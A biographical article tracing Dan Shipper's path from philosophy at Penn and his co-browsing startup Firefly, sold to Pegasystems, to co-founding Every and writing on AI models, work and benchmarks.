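# Dan Shipper's career from Penn and Firefly to Every

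## Philosophy at Penn and the Firefly startup

Dan Shipper is an American software founder and writer. While studying philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, he co-founded Firefly, a customer-support software startup. In 2014 he and his partners sold it to Pegasystems, a business-software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a period at Pegasystems, he founded Every with Nathan Baschez in 2020. Every began as a bundle of business newsletters under one subscription, and Shipper now runs it as a media and software company focused on AI at work.

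Shipper could program long before he went to Penn. At about ten, he read a biography of Bill Gates and decided to start a Microsoft competitor called Megasoft. He got as far as buying programming books. In high school he sold apps for the BlackBerry and the iPhone. One made a lost BlackBerry ring, even on silent, when it received an email containing a particular string of characters. He told Mercury, for its profile *What comes next?* (2025), that he chose philosophy because he wanted to know how to live a good life and thought no other major would teach him that.

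Shipper spent 2011 building as many apps as he could. By November, when Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, covered the project in *Student to build many apps in one year* (2011), he had released about twelve. Most never caught on, but he later described what he learned from two of his college projects in *How Firefly founder bootstrapped a 6-figure business from school*, an interview with Andrew Warner for the entrepreneurship site Mixergy. One project put a user's Facebook friends on a map. Shipper and his collaborators built it in 48 hours, the news site Mashable wrote about it, and some 50,000 people signed up, but they had no reason to return after looking at their map. The other, DomainPolish, sold feedback on websites. Shipper built only a landing page, a price list and a checkout; when someone paid, he ran the survey by hand on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace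 for tiny paid tasks. Sales jumped whenever a blog mentioned the site and then dried up. He sold it for what he remembered as roughly $4,000 and decided that his next product should earn recurring revenue from subscriptions.

He also blogged about this work as he did it, and the blog helped him more than most of the apps did. In April 2012 the San Francisco office-search company 42Floors published an open letter offering him a job. *Sophomore Recruited By Tech Companies, Jobless Seniors Enraged* (2012), in the student paper The Daily Pennsylvanian, reprinted the letter, which praised his posts that had reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Shipper stayed at Penn. Technical.ly's *Airtime cofounder Dan Shipper publicly courted by SF startup* (2012) reported that he meant to finish his degree and keep working on Airtime, an email-marketing startup. Airtime did not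 last, but knowing Jason Freedman, the 42Floors founder, later mattered to the company that replaced it.

### What Firefly did

The idea came from Shipper's father, who found it very hard to tell someone over the phone where to click on a website. He wanted a Battleship-style grid that would drop down over the page on both people's screens, so that he could say "look at E5". Shipper thought it was a terrible idea and passed it on to his Airtime partners, who liked it more than he did. They built a first version at PennApps, a 48-hour programming contest at Penn, and a second at another contest in Boston. Shipper attended neither contest. In the summer of 2012 the team dropped Airtime and worked on Firefly full time.

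They made co-browsing software, which lets two people see and act on the same web page at once without sharing the whole screen. A company added a few lines of JavaScript to its site. A customer who got stuck called the support line and clicked a link or a "support" button, and the agent then saw the page the customer was viewing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fund lets students follow entrepreneurial dreams* (2012) described a version in which the agent could highlight where the customer should look but could not take control. By 2014, each person had a mouse pointer on the page, and both could click links or type into the same form, much as two people edit one Google document.

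Highlighting took the team a while to get right. Their first version recorded a position, so a highlight at the top left of the agent's window appeared at the top left of the customer's. This failed when the two people used different browsers or devices, because the page layout differed. The team switched to identifying the element itself, such as a button or form field, on the agent's side and finding the same element on the customer's side, wherever it appeared. They easily got this working on one demonstration site, but it took the summer to make it work on nearly any site, in browsers as old as Internet Explorer 8.

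Screen-sharing tools such as GoToMeeting could in principle solve the father's problem, but they required a download and an installation, and Shipper had stayed on the phone while his father struggled through one. Firefly required neither. It was also more private, since the agent saw only the web page, not the customer's other browser tabs or open programs. For a bank or an insurer, that privacy probably mattered as much as avoiding the installation.

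### Customers and money

Firefly charged companies a monthly fee for each support representative who used it, while customers seeking help paid nothing. Business Insider's *A College Kid Gave Himself The Ultimate Graduation Gift* gave the range as $25 to $99 per representative, with a fixed monthly rate for large organisations. Shipper admitted to Warner that the list prices came from a spreadsheet of competitors' prices, and that he and his partners struggled with pricing more than anything else.

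For a year hardly anyone bought Firefly. First Round Review's *This 23-Year-Old Built and Sold His Startup While in School* (2014) put revenue for the first ten months at $11,000, which fits the $1,000 to $2,000 a month that Shipper described to Warner. Then several slow negotiations closed within two or three months in 2013. In May 2014 Shipper would give only a range for revenue, between $100,000 and $1 million; Wharton Magazine, published by Penn's business school, later put it in the mid-six figures. If that is an annual figure, revenue was around $40,000 a month, twenty to forty times the early level. Shipper described the jump as "a couple orders of magnitude", but a hundredfold increase would have taken revenue past his own upper limit. The company was profitable, partly because the founders paid themselves little; Business Insider reported a salary of less than $30,000.

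Firefly's customer counts are harder to interpret than its revenue. Pegasystems said Firefly had more than 5,000 small and medium-sized businesses as customers, and Business Insider reported over 6,000 customers. But 6,000 customers paying even the lowest list price for a single representative would have brought in $1.8 million a year, far more than Firefly earned. Most of these businesses probably came through one contract with Olark, a company that sold live-chat boxes for websites and had about 5,000 customers of its own. Firefly supplied the co-browsing feature in Olark's product, and Olark paid Firefly on behalf of all its customers.

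A few other large accounts made up much of the rest. Firefly's partner eMoney Advisor gave the software to about 7,000 financial advisers, who could use it to go through an online portfolio with a client. Washington State's health insurance exchange bought about 300 licences, enough for its whole contact centre, to help people enrol in plans under the Affordable Care Act. Technical.ly reported in its June 2014 coverage of Firefly's sale that another customer was one of the ten largest US retailers, which Shipper did not name.

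Firefly was bootstrapped, meaning it grew mainly on what its customers paid, with almost no outside investment. The exception was $20,000 from the Dorm Room Fund, a $500,000 fund set up by the venture firm First Round Capital, in which eleven students from Penn and Drexel chose the investments. Firefly was their first, in December 2012. When Technical.ly's *Firefly* (2012) asked why a team so fond of bootstrapping had accepted a cheque, Shipper called it "money on our own terms". He explained more fully in The Next Web's *Firefly raises $20K from First Round Capital’s Dorm Room Fund* (2012) that the investment was institutional backing for his view that founders did not have to drop out and move to San Francisco.

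Accounts differ on what the $20,000 did. Shipper told Warner about a week after graduating that the company never had to spend it. Wharton Magazine credited the investment with helping the team try marketing, including conference sponsorships, which brought press coverage and more customers. Shipper's account is first-hand and earlier, and needing the money was plainly never the motive. The cash therefore probably mattered less than what came with it: desks in First Round's office and, later, help negotiating the sale from Josh Kopelman, the firm's co-founder.

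### How they sold it

Shipper explained his sales methods in the Mixergy and First Round interviews. The main one was to sell before the product was ready. He and his co-founder Justin Meltzer guessed that companies with live chat on their websites would also want co-browsing, so they used a tool that listed such companies and emailed them cold. They also searched the alumni database of Wharton, Penn's business school, guessing that graduates would answer a student. On calls, they tried to say little and learn how the other person handled support day to day. Shipper's one firm rule was not to pitch to someone who had agreed to give advice unless that person asked for it. The team sold during business hours and wrote code at night.

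The team revised its guess after the calls. Companies with complicated sites, full of dashboards and enrolment forms, liked Firefly. Many retailers had no use for it, because their customers asked questions like "does this come in orange?", which could be answered without sharing a web page. The team also learned that most businesses with live chat were tiny. Signing them up one at a time would never bring in much business, so the team approached the chat companies instead. By Firefly's research, there were more than 60 of these, selling nearly identical products and looking for ways to stand out.

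They came to Olark this way, through an introduction from Freedman of 42Floors. Olark liked the demonstration at once but took about a year to sign. Shipper accepted the price Olark proposed, reasoning that a first customer has all the leverage, but kept a way out of the agreement in case the price proved wrong. Earlier, after the travel site Kayak showed interest at the Boston contest, the team had driven to its office with a document full of features and invented prices, only to learn that Expedia handled Kayak's customer support and that Kayak itself answered only email. After that, they asked more questions before travelling.

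Shipper's broader advice was to stay small and wait. He argued that startups sit on long plateaus and then jump, so a founder can't predict much about the eleventh month from ten bad ones. Firefly's revenue did follow that pattern, but plenty of startups never leave the plateau, and their founders are rarely interviewed about patience. First Round Review also belongs to the firm whose fund had backed Firefly, and its article presents the sale as a vindication. Shipper was more careful than the headline, telling Warner that his success "could just be luck".

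### The sale to Pegasystems

On 9 June 2014, Pegasystems (2014) announced an agreement to buy Profeatable Corporation, Firefly's legal name, and expected to close the deal early in the third quarter. Neither side gave a price. Later accounts describe it only roughly, as "multiple millions" in First Round Review and Wharton Magazine and "several million" in Mercury's profile.

Pegasystems disclosed the price in a note to its quarterly report for the period ending 30 September 2014, *Form 10-Q* (2014). It had acquired all of Profeatable's stock on 1 July for $2.3 million in cash. Profeatable had $0.2 million in its accounts, so the net cost was about $2.1 million. Pegasystems still had to pay $1.1 million of the price, within a year or sooner if Firefly met certain performance milestones.

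Pegasystems' annual report for 2014, *Form 10-K*, is less useful because it combines three purchases into one line, with $6.3 million in cash, including $2.1 million of cash acquired, plus $1.1 million due in 2015. The last amount matches Firefly's deferred payment, but the combined total is about three times Firefly's price.

Another figure in circulation, as much as $1.5 million, is an estimate of how much the deal would lower Pegasystems' 2014 earnings, not the purchase price. Pegasystems had warned shareholders that earnings would fall by one to two cents a share, which the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dorm Room Fund's Firefly sold to Pegasystems* converted into the dollar total. The estimate covered acquisition costs, the gradual write-off of what Pegasystems had bought, and stock-based pay.

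So "multiple millions" is just about right and "several" is a stretch, at least for the cash. The founders may also have received stock, since Pegasystems granted share awards in connection with its 2014 acquisitions, but it didn't publish an amount for Firefly's team. Either way, the sum was modest for the field. Shipper had told Warner that a competitor with about 20 employees and substantial investment had sold for around $80 million, while Firefly had two full-time staff and three contractors. Kopelman told the Inquirer that the Dorm Room Fund made a profit on its $20,000 investment, but the fund would not say how much.

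Those two full-time staff were Shipper and Meltzer. Firefly also had a third founder, Patrick Leahy, though reports of the sale usually call only the other two the founders. In December 2012 Technical.ly and the Inquirer named Leahy, a Wharton student, as a partner in Firefly, and Wharton Magazine still listed him as a co-founder after the sale. By May 2014 Shipper spoke of himself and one co-founder, so Leahy had left the daily work at some point in between.

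Shipper also finished selling his company several weeks after he graduated, rather than at the same moment. According to Business Insider, he graduated on 18 May and then flew to Boston to finish negotiations that had already run for two months. First Round Review placed the degree and the sale in the same month, but the sale was announced three weeks after the ceremony and closed on 1 July, more than six weeks after it. The Mixergy interview took place between the ceremony and the closing. In it, Shipper described being acquired as something that might happen one day, "a long road", although the talks were nearly done. He did warn Warner that there were things he could not discuss in public. He and Meltzer then joined Pegasystems in New York, where their product became Pega Co-Browse.

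## From Pegasystems to a bundle of newsletters

Shipper continued to run Firefly at Pegasystems, where it was one product in a company of more than 2,600 people. Technical.ly reported that Pegasystems would build the software into its customer-support platform and also keep it as a standalone product. In *Dan Shipper*, a profile on the contact-management service Mesh, Shipper called himself "the principal on the Firefly business" and said he was responsible for product management, engineering, marketing strategy and training Pegasystems' 300 salespeople. By his account, the customers included some of the world's largest financial-services and insurance companies.

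His accounts of the following years are brief and don't say when he left. In Metamuse's *Media empires with Dan Shipper* (2021), a podcast episode from the makers of the iPad app Muse, he said he ran the Firefly business for "a little while" and then spent a couple of years working out what to do with his life. When his colleague Kieran O'Hare profiled him for his own newsletter in *Dan Shipper*, he said "several years" instead. Since his next venture began five years after the sale, he probably left between 2015 and 2017. Before starting that venture, he did some investing, worked in a startup incubator, tried many small software projects and wrote four drafts of a novel.

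### A newsletter as customer research

Shipper still wanted to build software, and he kept returning to an idea from his time running Firefly. As a student with a company, he had to absorb customer feedback, mentors' advice and a lot of reading, most of which he didn't expect to need until later. He told O'Hare that he sometimes answered the company's 24-hour support line in the middle of the night and sat a final exam the next morning. He wanted better tools for storing what he learned and finding it again, along the lines of the note-taking apps Roam and Notion, but he didn't know exactly what to build.

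In autumn 2019 Shipper started Superorganizers, a newsletter of interviews with people about how they organised their work. He thought of these as customer interviews that would teach him what a productivity product should do, and he expected publishing them to gather an audience to sell it to. Firefly's founders had used their sales calls in much the same way, but this time other people wanted to read the answers.

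Interviews also helped the newsletter grow. In Indie Hackers' *Writing Newsletters for a Living*, a podcast interview, Shipper explained that guests who liked the finished piece would share it, which brought in new readers and made it easier to attract better-known guests. But some guests never shared the piece, and some famous ones repeated answers they had given many times before. Paying subscribers got something practical from the interviews, such as a guide to one guest's note-taking method or a copy of another's Notion setup.

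The newsletter soon took priority over the software. Shipper found that he could make a business out of writing, which he had not seriously considered before. The research did lead to one product. According to Mercury, in 2020 he released an early version of Sparkle, a tool for tidying a computer's desktop, but it attracted little attention.

### Nathan Baschez and Divinations

Shipper thought people were more likely to pay for newsletters about business than about most other subjects, and he wanted to start more of them. He called Nathan Baschez, a friend who had discovered Shipper through his essays on Hacker News. Baschez had been Substack's first employee, at a service that lets writers sell newsletter subscriptions, and had since left to look for a company to start.

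He had already worked at several startups. Castiglione's *How I Learned to Code with Nathan Baschez* lists Dash, a learn-to-code app that the training company General Assembly bought; Product Hunt, a site for new products, which he helped create; Hardbound, a visual storytelling app; and the podcast studio Gimlet Media. At Substack he had argued that well-known writers would not join for 90% of their subscription revenue alone, and that the company should also offer money up front and help with marketing. Substack lacked the capacity to do this at the time but later did. Every would offer writers something similar.

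Baschez launched Divinations, a newsletter on business strategy, in December 2019. He had started studying strategy to understand why his previous startup had failed, and in the newsletter he explained the standard theories and analyzed particular companies. He and Shipper were already discussing a larger group of newsletters, but they put the idea aside for several months while each built his own paying readership. Baschez later said they needed to learn what it took before they could credibly ask other writers to join them.

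### The price of two newsletters

They combined the two on 13 April 2020. Divinations cost $20 a month and Superorganizers $15, or $35 for both. The bundle cost $15 a month for the first 24 hours and $20 after that, the same as Divinations alone. Shipper and Baschez (2020), in *Introducing the Superorganizers + Divinations Bundle!*, advertised the first-day price as a 60% discount. The actual discount was 57%, falling to 43% after the first day. Existing Divinations subscribers could add Superorganizers for free by replying to an email from Baschez.

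Substack did not yet support bundles, so the founders set up a third publication called Everything, copied every post into it, and sent its subscribers a weekly digest.

Selling two newsletters for the price of one looks like a way to lose money, but it can bring in more, because readers value the two differently. Suppose there are four readers, with these invented limits on what each would pay per month:

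| Reader | Limit for Superorganizers | Limit for Divinations | Pays when sold separately | Pays for the $20 bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 | $6 | $15 | $20 |
| B | $3 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| C | $9 | $12 | $0 | $20 |
| D | $15 | $20 | $35 | $20 |
| Total | | | $70 | $80 |

Most of the gain comes from reader C, who likes both newsletters but neither enough to pay full price. The loss comes from D, who would have bought both separately. With a second reader like D, separate sales would bring in more than the bundle, $105 to $100. The bundle therefore earns more when many readers are casual and few are devoted to everything in it.

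Shipper and Baschez made the same argument on their podcast in June 2020 (*Talk Therapy #4 transcript*). Baschez compared the bundle to Spotify. Most people never bought an album every month, he argued, so $10 a month from each could bring in more than their occasional purchases had. Shipper divided a writer's readers into "super fans", who would subscribe directly, and casual fans, who would not.

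They were about to test this with Tiago Forte, a productivity teacher whose course Shipper had once taken. Forte would keep selling his newsletter, Praxis, himself for about $10 a month, and would also license it to the bundle. The bundle would pay him the "vast majority" of the revenue from readers he sent. Since the bundle cost $20, any share over half would earn him more, before fees, than a direct subscriber did. The founders bet on how many paying subscribers the launch would bring in its first 24 hours. Baschez calculated 80. Shipper guessed 100 based on the April launch, when they had combined their own newsletters, so that launch had probably brought in a similar number.

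### Who gets the subscriber's money

As more writers joined, the founders needed a way to divide the money from each subscription among them. They explained their method later in 2020 to Jacob Cohen Donnelly, in *Dan Shipper & Nathan Baschez on Building Everything*. A year's subscription cost $200, and Baschez thought about $170 of that remained after payment and Substack fees. The company sent each new subscriber a form to name the one newsletter they had mainly signed up to read. It credited all of that subscriber's money to that newsletter, then split it with the writer according to the writer's contract.

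Not everyone filled in the form, so the company divided the money from those who didn't in the same proportions as the answers. If 100 people subscribed, 60 answered and 18 of those (30%) named one newsletter, it would also get credit for 30% of the other 40, for a total of 30 subscribers and $5,100. A writer on a half share would receive $2,550. The form also asked who had referred the subscriber, and if it was a writer in the bundle, that writer earned a fee until the subscriber cancelled. At the end of each month, Baschez ran the calculations with scripts and the founders checked the results by hand.

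The founders chose a survey because they disliked what the alternatives encouraged. Paying by the article or by views rewards sensational headlines, and paying by reading time rewards length. Shipper wanted to reward a reader's trust in a particular writer. In Axios' *Newsletters are growing up and leaving the coop* (2021), he said the aim was to measure "who would leave with you if you left the bundle", which the company called marginal churn contribution. Under this method, a new writer would not necessarily reduce everyone else's pay if they brought in new subscribers.

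But the form measured this only roughly. Reader C in the table would name Divinations, and Superorganizers would get nothing, although C would cancel if either newsletter left. Readers like C make a bundle worthwhile, but they are the ones a single answer describes least accurately. A writer who was everybody's second favourite could help keep hundreds of subscribers and earn nothing from them beyond referral fees. Shipper acknowledged the problem and was considering asking for second and third choices.

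People's tastes also change after they sign up, so the founders planned to ask again after a few months and move the money if the answer had changed. They had not yet done so when they spoke to Donnelly. Baschez admitted that people who ignored the form might differ from those who answered it. He called the method "kind of not gameable", which seems optimistic, since writers could ask readers to name them on the form. He also expected the method to break as more writers joined, and said it would eventually need proper software and an audit. Until then, it depended on a small group who trusted one another.

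### The writer collective

By January 2021 the bundle had eight newsletters and almost 2,400 paying subscribers, according to *Introducing Every*, the essay in which Shipper and Baschez announced its new form. At $200 a year each, those subscriptions would bring in about $480,000 a year before fees. The founders had outgrown Substack, which was designed for writers working alone, so they moved everything to a publishing system that Baschez had built largely himself. They also renamed the company Every.

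They also raised a round led by the venture firm Bedrock Capital. Axios reported the amount as $600,000, and Shipper later said it was $600,000 to $700,000. Shipper, who had bootstrapped Firefly, still preferred to avoid investors, while Baschez wanted to take their money. They compromised on a small round and told investors that it might be the last. On Metamuse, Shipper compared venture capital to an anti-gravity machine that weakens your bones if you stay in it too long.

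Shipper and Baschez called Every a "writer collective", somewhere between starting a Substack and working for *The New York Times*. The writer in charge of a newsletter, called a Lead, would typically get half the profit from the subscriptions credited to it, with no upper limit. Axios reported the share as about half the revenue, which would be more money for the writer because profit excludes costs. Every would also pay an advance to a Lead whose newsletter had no subscribers yet, and it negotiated minimum monthly payments with writers who needed them. It paid freelance and salaried contributors regardless of how many subscriptions their work sold.

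Leads chose their own subjects and wrote in their own voice. Every gave them editors, producers for live shows, and a place to get comments from other writers. The founders checked that each piece met a basic standard. Sharing the work was also meant to spare writers the weekly deadlines that had burned out both founders.

The promise on ownership was narrower. A Lead who left could take a copy of the newsletter's email list to keep in touch with its readers. Copyright depended on the deal. Forte and others who arrived with an established newsletter kept the copyright and licensed it to the bundle. The founders had not settled who would own writing the company had paid for. They told Donnelly that the company might own it, or the writer might own it and license it back. The founders had signed their own two newsletters over to the company.

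The collective grew quickly at first, reaching 12 publications and 21 writers by April 2021, according to Axios' *Writer collectives gain steam amid a strengthening creator economy* (2021). But in Every's *Year Two* (2022), Baschez wrote that he had been wrong about how fast to add writers and how widely their subjects could range. He had assumed that readers would pick the newsletters they liked, but when each newsletter had to explain its own appeal, the whole made little sense to them. He had learned that Every worked much better as "pretty much just a new kind of magazine", with one central editorial identity.

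Baschez had also changed his mind about advertising. The founders had tried it once in 2020, charging a technology podcast $1,000 per issue, but he had opposed making it a regular business because he thought it would distract them from subscriptions. By January 2022 Every was selling ads, and he said they had improved the business "in every way".

The pay scheme seems to have outlasted the loose federation of newsletters it was designed for. Shipper still described the 50% profit share as current in November 2021, two months before Baschez's essay. Baschez had spent 2021 managing and editing, and he missed writing and building things. He cut his meetings to one or two a day so he could do both again, and later left to run Lex, an AI writing app that started inside Every.

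## Shipper as Every's main writer on AI

By the time Baschez left to run Lex, Shipper was writing about AI almost every week. Some later profiles date his interest to 2020. A profile on the notes site DSebastien, for example, says he went "all-in on AI" because of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year.

Shipper's articles suggest that he turned to AI in late 2022. In the second half of 2020 he interviewed a YouTube doctor about productivity and a software executive about email, and in June 2022 he recommended a book on meditation. The earliest AI essay listed on his author page at Every, "AI and the Age of the Individual", appeared on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December he wrote about building a chatbot from his favourite podcast, and from late January 2023 AI was his usual subject. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), his long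 essay on AI and jobs, he also dated the company's coverage of AI agents to 2022. These are systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a document editor. GPT-3 may still have drawn him in, since one of his columns in February 2023 was about an investor who used it to automate parts of his job, though the model was more than two years old by then.

### Deciding to be a writer

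In September 2023 Shipper published *Admitting What Is Obvious*, an essay about what he wanted his job to be. He wrote that he had been pretending to be a founder who also liked to write, but was really a writer who also liked to build businesses. He had resisted the idea because he thought it meant no longer being a founder and losing the chance to build an important company and earn a lot of money. Looking back, he saw his decision to start a publication after Firefly as a clue, because it let him write while still calling himself a founder.

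It helped Shipper to find people who both ran a company and did creative work for it. His main example was Bill Simmons, who ran The Ringer, a sports and pop-culture site, as chief executive and hosted its leading podcast. As Shipper understood it, Simmons made his show, developed talent and left the rest of the business to a few trusted operators. Technology founders usually run the business themselves and hire other people for the creative work. Shipper argued that in a company built around a creator, the founder should make the product.

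Shipper handed over some of the daily operations, recommitted to writing a weekly column and said he would announce a few key hires. Seven weeks later, Every announced that Kate Lee was joining as editor-in-chief. When a reader commented that someone who had already sold a company could afford such a choice, Shipper agreed that the sale had given him more opportunity to work out what he wanted.

About a year later, Shipper republished the essay and added a note attributing everything that had since happened at Every to this realisation. The realisation probably changed how he spent his week, but it can't explain why he wrote about AI, because he had already been doing that for ten months.

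### The column, the podcast and the vibe checks

In his column, Chain of Thought, Shipper often begins with a change he has noticed in his own work or his colleagues', and argues that it will spread to everyone else. He can write a 500- to 1,000-word piece in an hour or two. In autumn 2025 he also began using the column to publish parts of a book about the worldview he had developed from working with AI. *Seeing Business Like a Language Model* (2025) was the third part.

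Longer essays are much harder for him. In the podcast *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, he told Brandon Gell, Every's chief operating officer, how he wrote the 8,000-word "After Automation". He threw out four or five versions. Each morning he dictated the whole argument, then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what he was really trying to say, and rejected its answers until one seemed right. Once he had several thousand words, he used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, to turn the latest draft into audio, which he listened to on his way to the office.

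Shipper's podcast AI & I was running by the start of December 2023 under its first name, How Do You Use ChatGPT? For the show, he adapted the method of Superorganizers, his earlier interviews about how people organise their work, and had guests show how they used AI tools. Nat Eliason, who had once written a newsletter for the bundle, used ChatGPT to choose books, and the writing teacher David Perell used it to find anecdotes and read old texts. Later guests included better-known technology figures, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

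A vibe check is Every's hands-on review of a new AI model, often written with access before release. Shipper and other staff try the model on their own jobs instead of relying on published scores. For *Vibe Check: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), they spent the weekend before the announcement using the model for coding and long agent tasks. Later reviews include a Reach Test, in which named employees say whether they would use the model in their daily work and rate it on a four-step scale from "paradigm shift" to "trash release".

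These reviews involve a conflict of interest. Every tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release and builds its own products on such models, and Shipper has friends at the labs. A lab that disliked a review could withdraw Every's early access. In Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, the technology journalist Casey Newton asked Shipper whether a harsh review of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had damaged the relationship.

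Shipper replied that the labs ask for Every's opinion before it publishes anything, because they would rather hear about a weakness early from Every than later from a crowd of users. He admitted that they would probably prefer Every not to publish a damning review, and that the conversations occasionally become heated. But he thought the labs had a worse conflict of interest, and that someone else has to compare their models because nobody trusts a company to compare its own with its rivals'.

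*Vibe Check: Sonnet 5* (2026) does show that Every will publish criticism. Anthropic presented Sonnet 5 as nearly as good as its larger Opus 4.8 and cheaper. Staff writer Katie Parrott reported in the review that even at its highest setting, Sonnet 5 only matched Opus 4.8 at low-to-medium effort, and cost more per task. Kieran Klaassen, who runs Every's email product, watched it work on a broken piece of software for three hours without progress. Austin Tedesco, the head of growth, asked both models for the same follow-up email. Opus asked questions first and wrote a draft that was nearly ready to send, while Sonnet's draft needed rewriting line by line.

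Other testers had the same complaint about cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* that the model's lower price saved users little because it needed so many tokens, the small units of text that labs charge for. Microsoft (2026) found that Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens as its predecessor on a typical software-design task, which far outweighed the one-third cut in price per token.

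The review may have hurt Anthropic less than its tone suggests, since many of the alternatives the testers preferred were Anthropic's own more expensive models. Every has criticised OpenAI too. In September 2026 its email *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* praised GPT-6 Astra's writing and designs but preferred Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for complicated apps. So there's little sign that Every favours one lab. A bias towards AI companies in general would be harder to detect. Shipper told Newton that Every was an arbiter between the labs and that it worked "in partnership" with them to improve AI, and those two roles will sometimes conflict.

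### Managing models, and writing with them

Shipper set out his idea of the "allocation economy" in *The Knowledge Economy Is Over. Welcome to the Allocation Economy* (January 2024). He had noticed that much of what he thought of as his intelligence was summarising. His emails summarised meetings, and his articles summarised books. ChatGPT could now do the summarising while he directed and edited it. If the same happened to other people, he argued, employers would pay them less for what they knew and more for how well they allocated work, which meant choosing what to do, judging whether the result was good enough, and fixing it when it wasn't. Even junior employees would become "model managers", who would need skills that today only managers of people need, such as judging talent and estimating how long a project will take.

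To show how rare those skills were, he wrote that the United States had about 1 million managers, or 12% of the workforce. The two figures conflict, because 12% of a workforce of more than 160 million is about 20 million people. The country has far more than 1 million managers, but that doesn't affect his prediction about everyone else.

He was still presenting the idea at a conference in Lisbon in late 2025, according to Web Summit's *The allocation economy*. By May 2026 Every's engineers had stopped writing code by hand and spent their days instructing agents and reviewing the results, much as he had predicted. But he had come to think that delegation was the less important way of working. For complex, original work he preferred tools such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a person and several agents share a workspace and the person can interrupt at any time. That is less like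 managing an employee than micromanaging one, and his original essay had listed managing without micromanaging among the skills people would need.

Shipper also thinks authorship depends more on judgment than on who types the words. When Newton asked how words could be a writer's own if an AI wrote them, Shipper asked whether Newton had ever accepted an editor's suggested change. He thinks people who publish writing under their own name have to know what they think and make the text express it. He is more relaxed about practical guides. Every often credits AI as a co-writer on these and lets it write whole passages, partly because Shipper expects readers to give the guides to their own agents.

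The comparison with an editor works well for small changes but less well for the case Newton then raised, in which AI drafts an entire passage, because an editor normally starts from the writer's own draft. Shipper said his lines were "in pencil" and that he was trying to work out what people would accept once the technology felt ordinary. He noted that people once took offence at typewritten letters because they looked impersonal. He also called it a "dirty secret" that almost every writer now uses AI and most don't admit it. He may be right, but he offered no evidence, and as a host who interviews people about their use of AI, he will meet an unusual number of writers who use it.

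### Why automation might create work for experts

Shipper's main argument about jobs begins with how labs train AI models, which learn from what he calls the residue of human expertise: the code, articles, designs and support tickets people left after solving earlier problems. Anyone can now buy that competence cheaply, so people without training start doing work that once required an expert, such as marketers making video thumbnails and operations staff submitting code.

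Most of this work is nearly right, but the new problem differs a little from those in the training data. Everyone is also using the same few models, so the results look alike and lose value as they pile up. People then need experts to adapt the work to the situation, build systems that catch common mistakes, and attempt projects that were previously too difficult. At Every, for example, Gell said he often submits code without knowing whether it works, and an engineer thanks him for the idea and completely rewrites the code.

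As evidence from outside the company, Shipper cited OpenClaw, an open-source project for building AI agents. By mid-May 2026 people had submitted 44,469 proposed code changes to it, including 3,990 since the start of that month. Kubernetes, one of the most popular open-source projects, received about 5,200 in all of 2022. Handling so many submissions takes work, but the figures don't show that projects hire more experts to do it. They could also reject most of the changes or have AI review them.

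Every's own hiring is weak evidence too, because a growing startup would probably have hired people anyway. Some of its automation has also replaced human work. In one week in May, its customer-service agent closed 81 of 202 support conversations without human help. Shipper says this frees the customer-service manager for harder cases, which is plausible at a small company, but a call centre that handles mostly simple requests might need fewer people.

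In the essay, he said his argument that AI creates more work applied to expert knowledge work, not to every job. He was less careful with Gell the next day, telling listeners that they will have a job and needn't worry if they "ride the models", which means learning to use each new one as it arrives. He was sceptical of companies that blamed AI for layoffs. He thought many were already struggling or changing strategy, and said some had dismissed customer-service staff and then asked them back. He accepted that companies would reorganise and that the transition would affect real people.

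Shipper had taken the threat to workers more seriously in a September 2023 column, where he imagined a last job in which people would train an AI to replace them and then share the profits indefinitely. He told Gell that employment assumes a company must keep paying someone for the work to continue, which stops being true if doing the job once teaches a machine to do it. He now sees a practical problem, because such training data can become outdated within weeks.

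### Do better scores become better work?

One objection is that the need for experts may be temporary because the models keep improving. Shipper answered it again in November 2026, when he told Allie Garfinkle of Fortune that he expected progress to continue but also expected a gap between the charts and "actually better work by people". He said Every's job was to fill that gap (*Every raises $17.5 million at $110 million valuation*, 2026).

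His explanation is that a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, measures performance on a problem that a person has already framed. He built his own from Proof, Every's document editor, which he had coded by instructing AI and which kept breaking. In the test, an agent has to rewrite the program from first principles. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100, about 30 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.7, while experienced human engineers using AI scored in the high 80s or low 90s. But the instructions already specify that a rewrite is needed and roughly where the trouble lies. Shipper expected an agent instructed only to fix the recurring errors to score near zero, because it would patch them one at a time. He argued that once models can do the rewrite, the hard part will be deciding when a rewrite is worth doing, and people will build a new test for that.

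Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to Shipper's claim by giving models its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This 17-point gap supports Shipper's claim well.

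Shipper's explanation may not account for the whole gap, however. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) pointed out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that labs sometimes train models for the tests. Better tests and training could fix both problems without changing who frames the work. The gap is also changing quickly. In that October article, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in under a month.

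The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a former guest on AI & I, doubts that the gap will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027. Patel starts with mathematics, where models struggled with school competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous challenges, in 2026. Patel accepts that models are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking important new questions. But AI research contains many well-defined problems, such as finding a more efficient way to train a model, and solving enough of them could produce systems without today's weaknesses.

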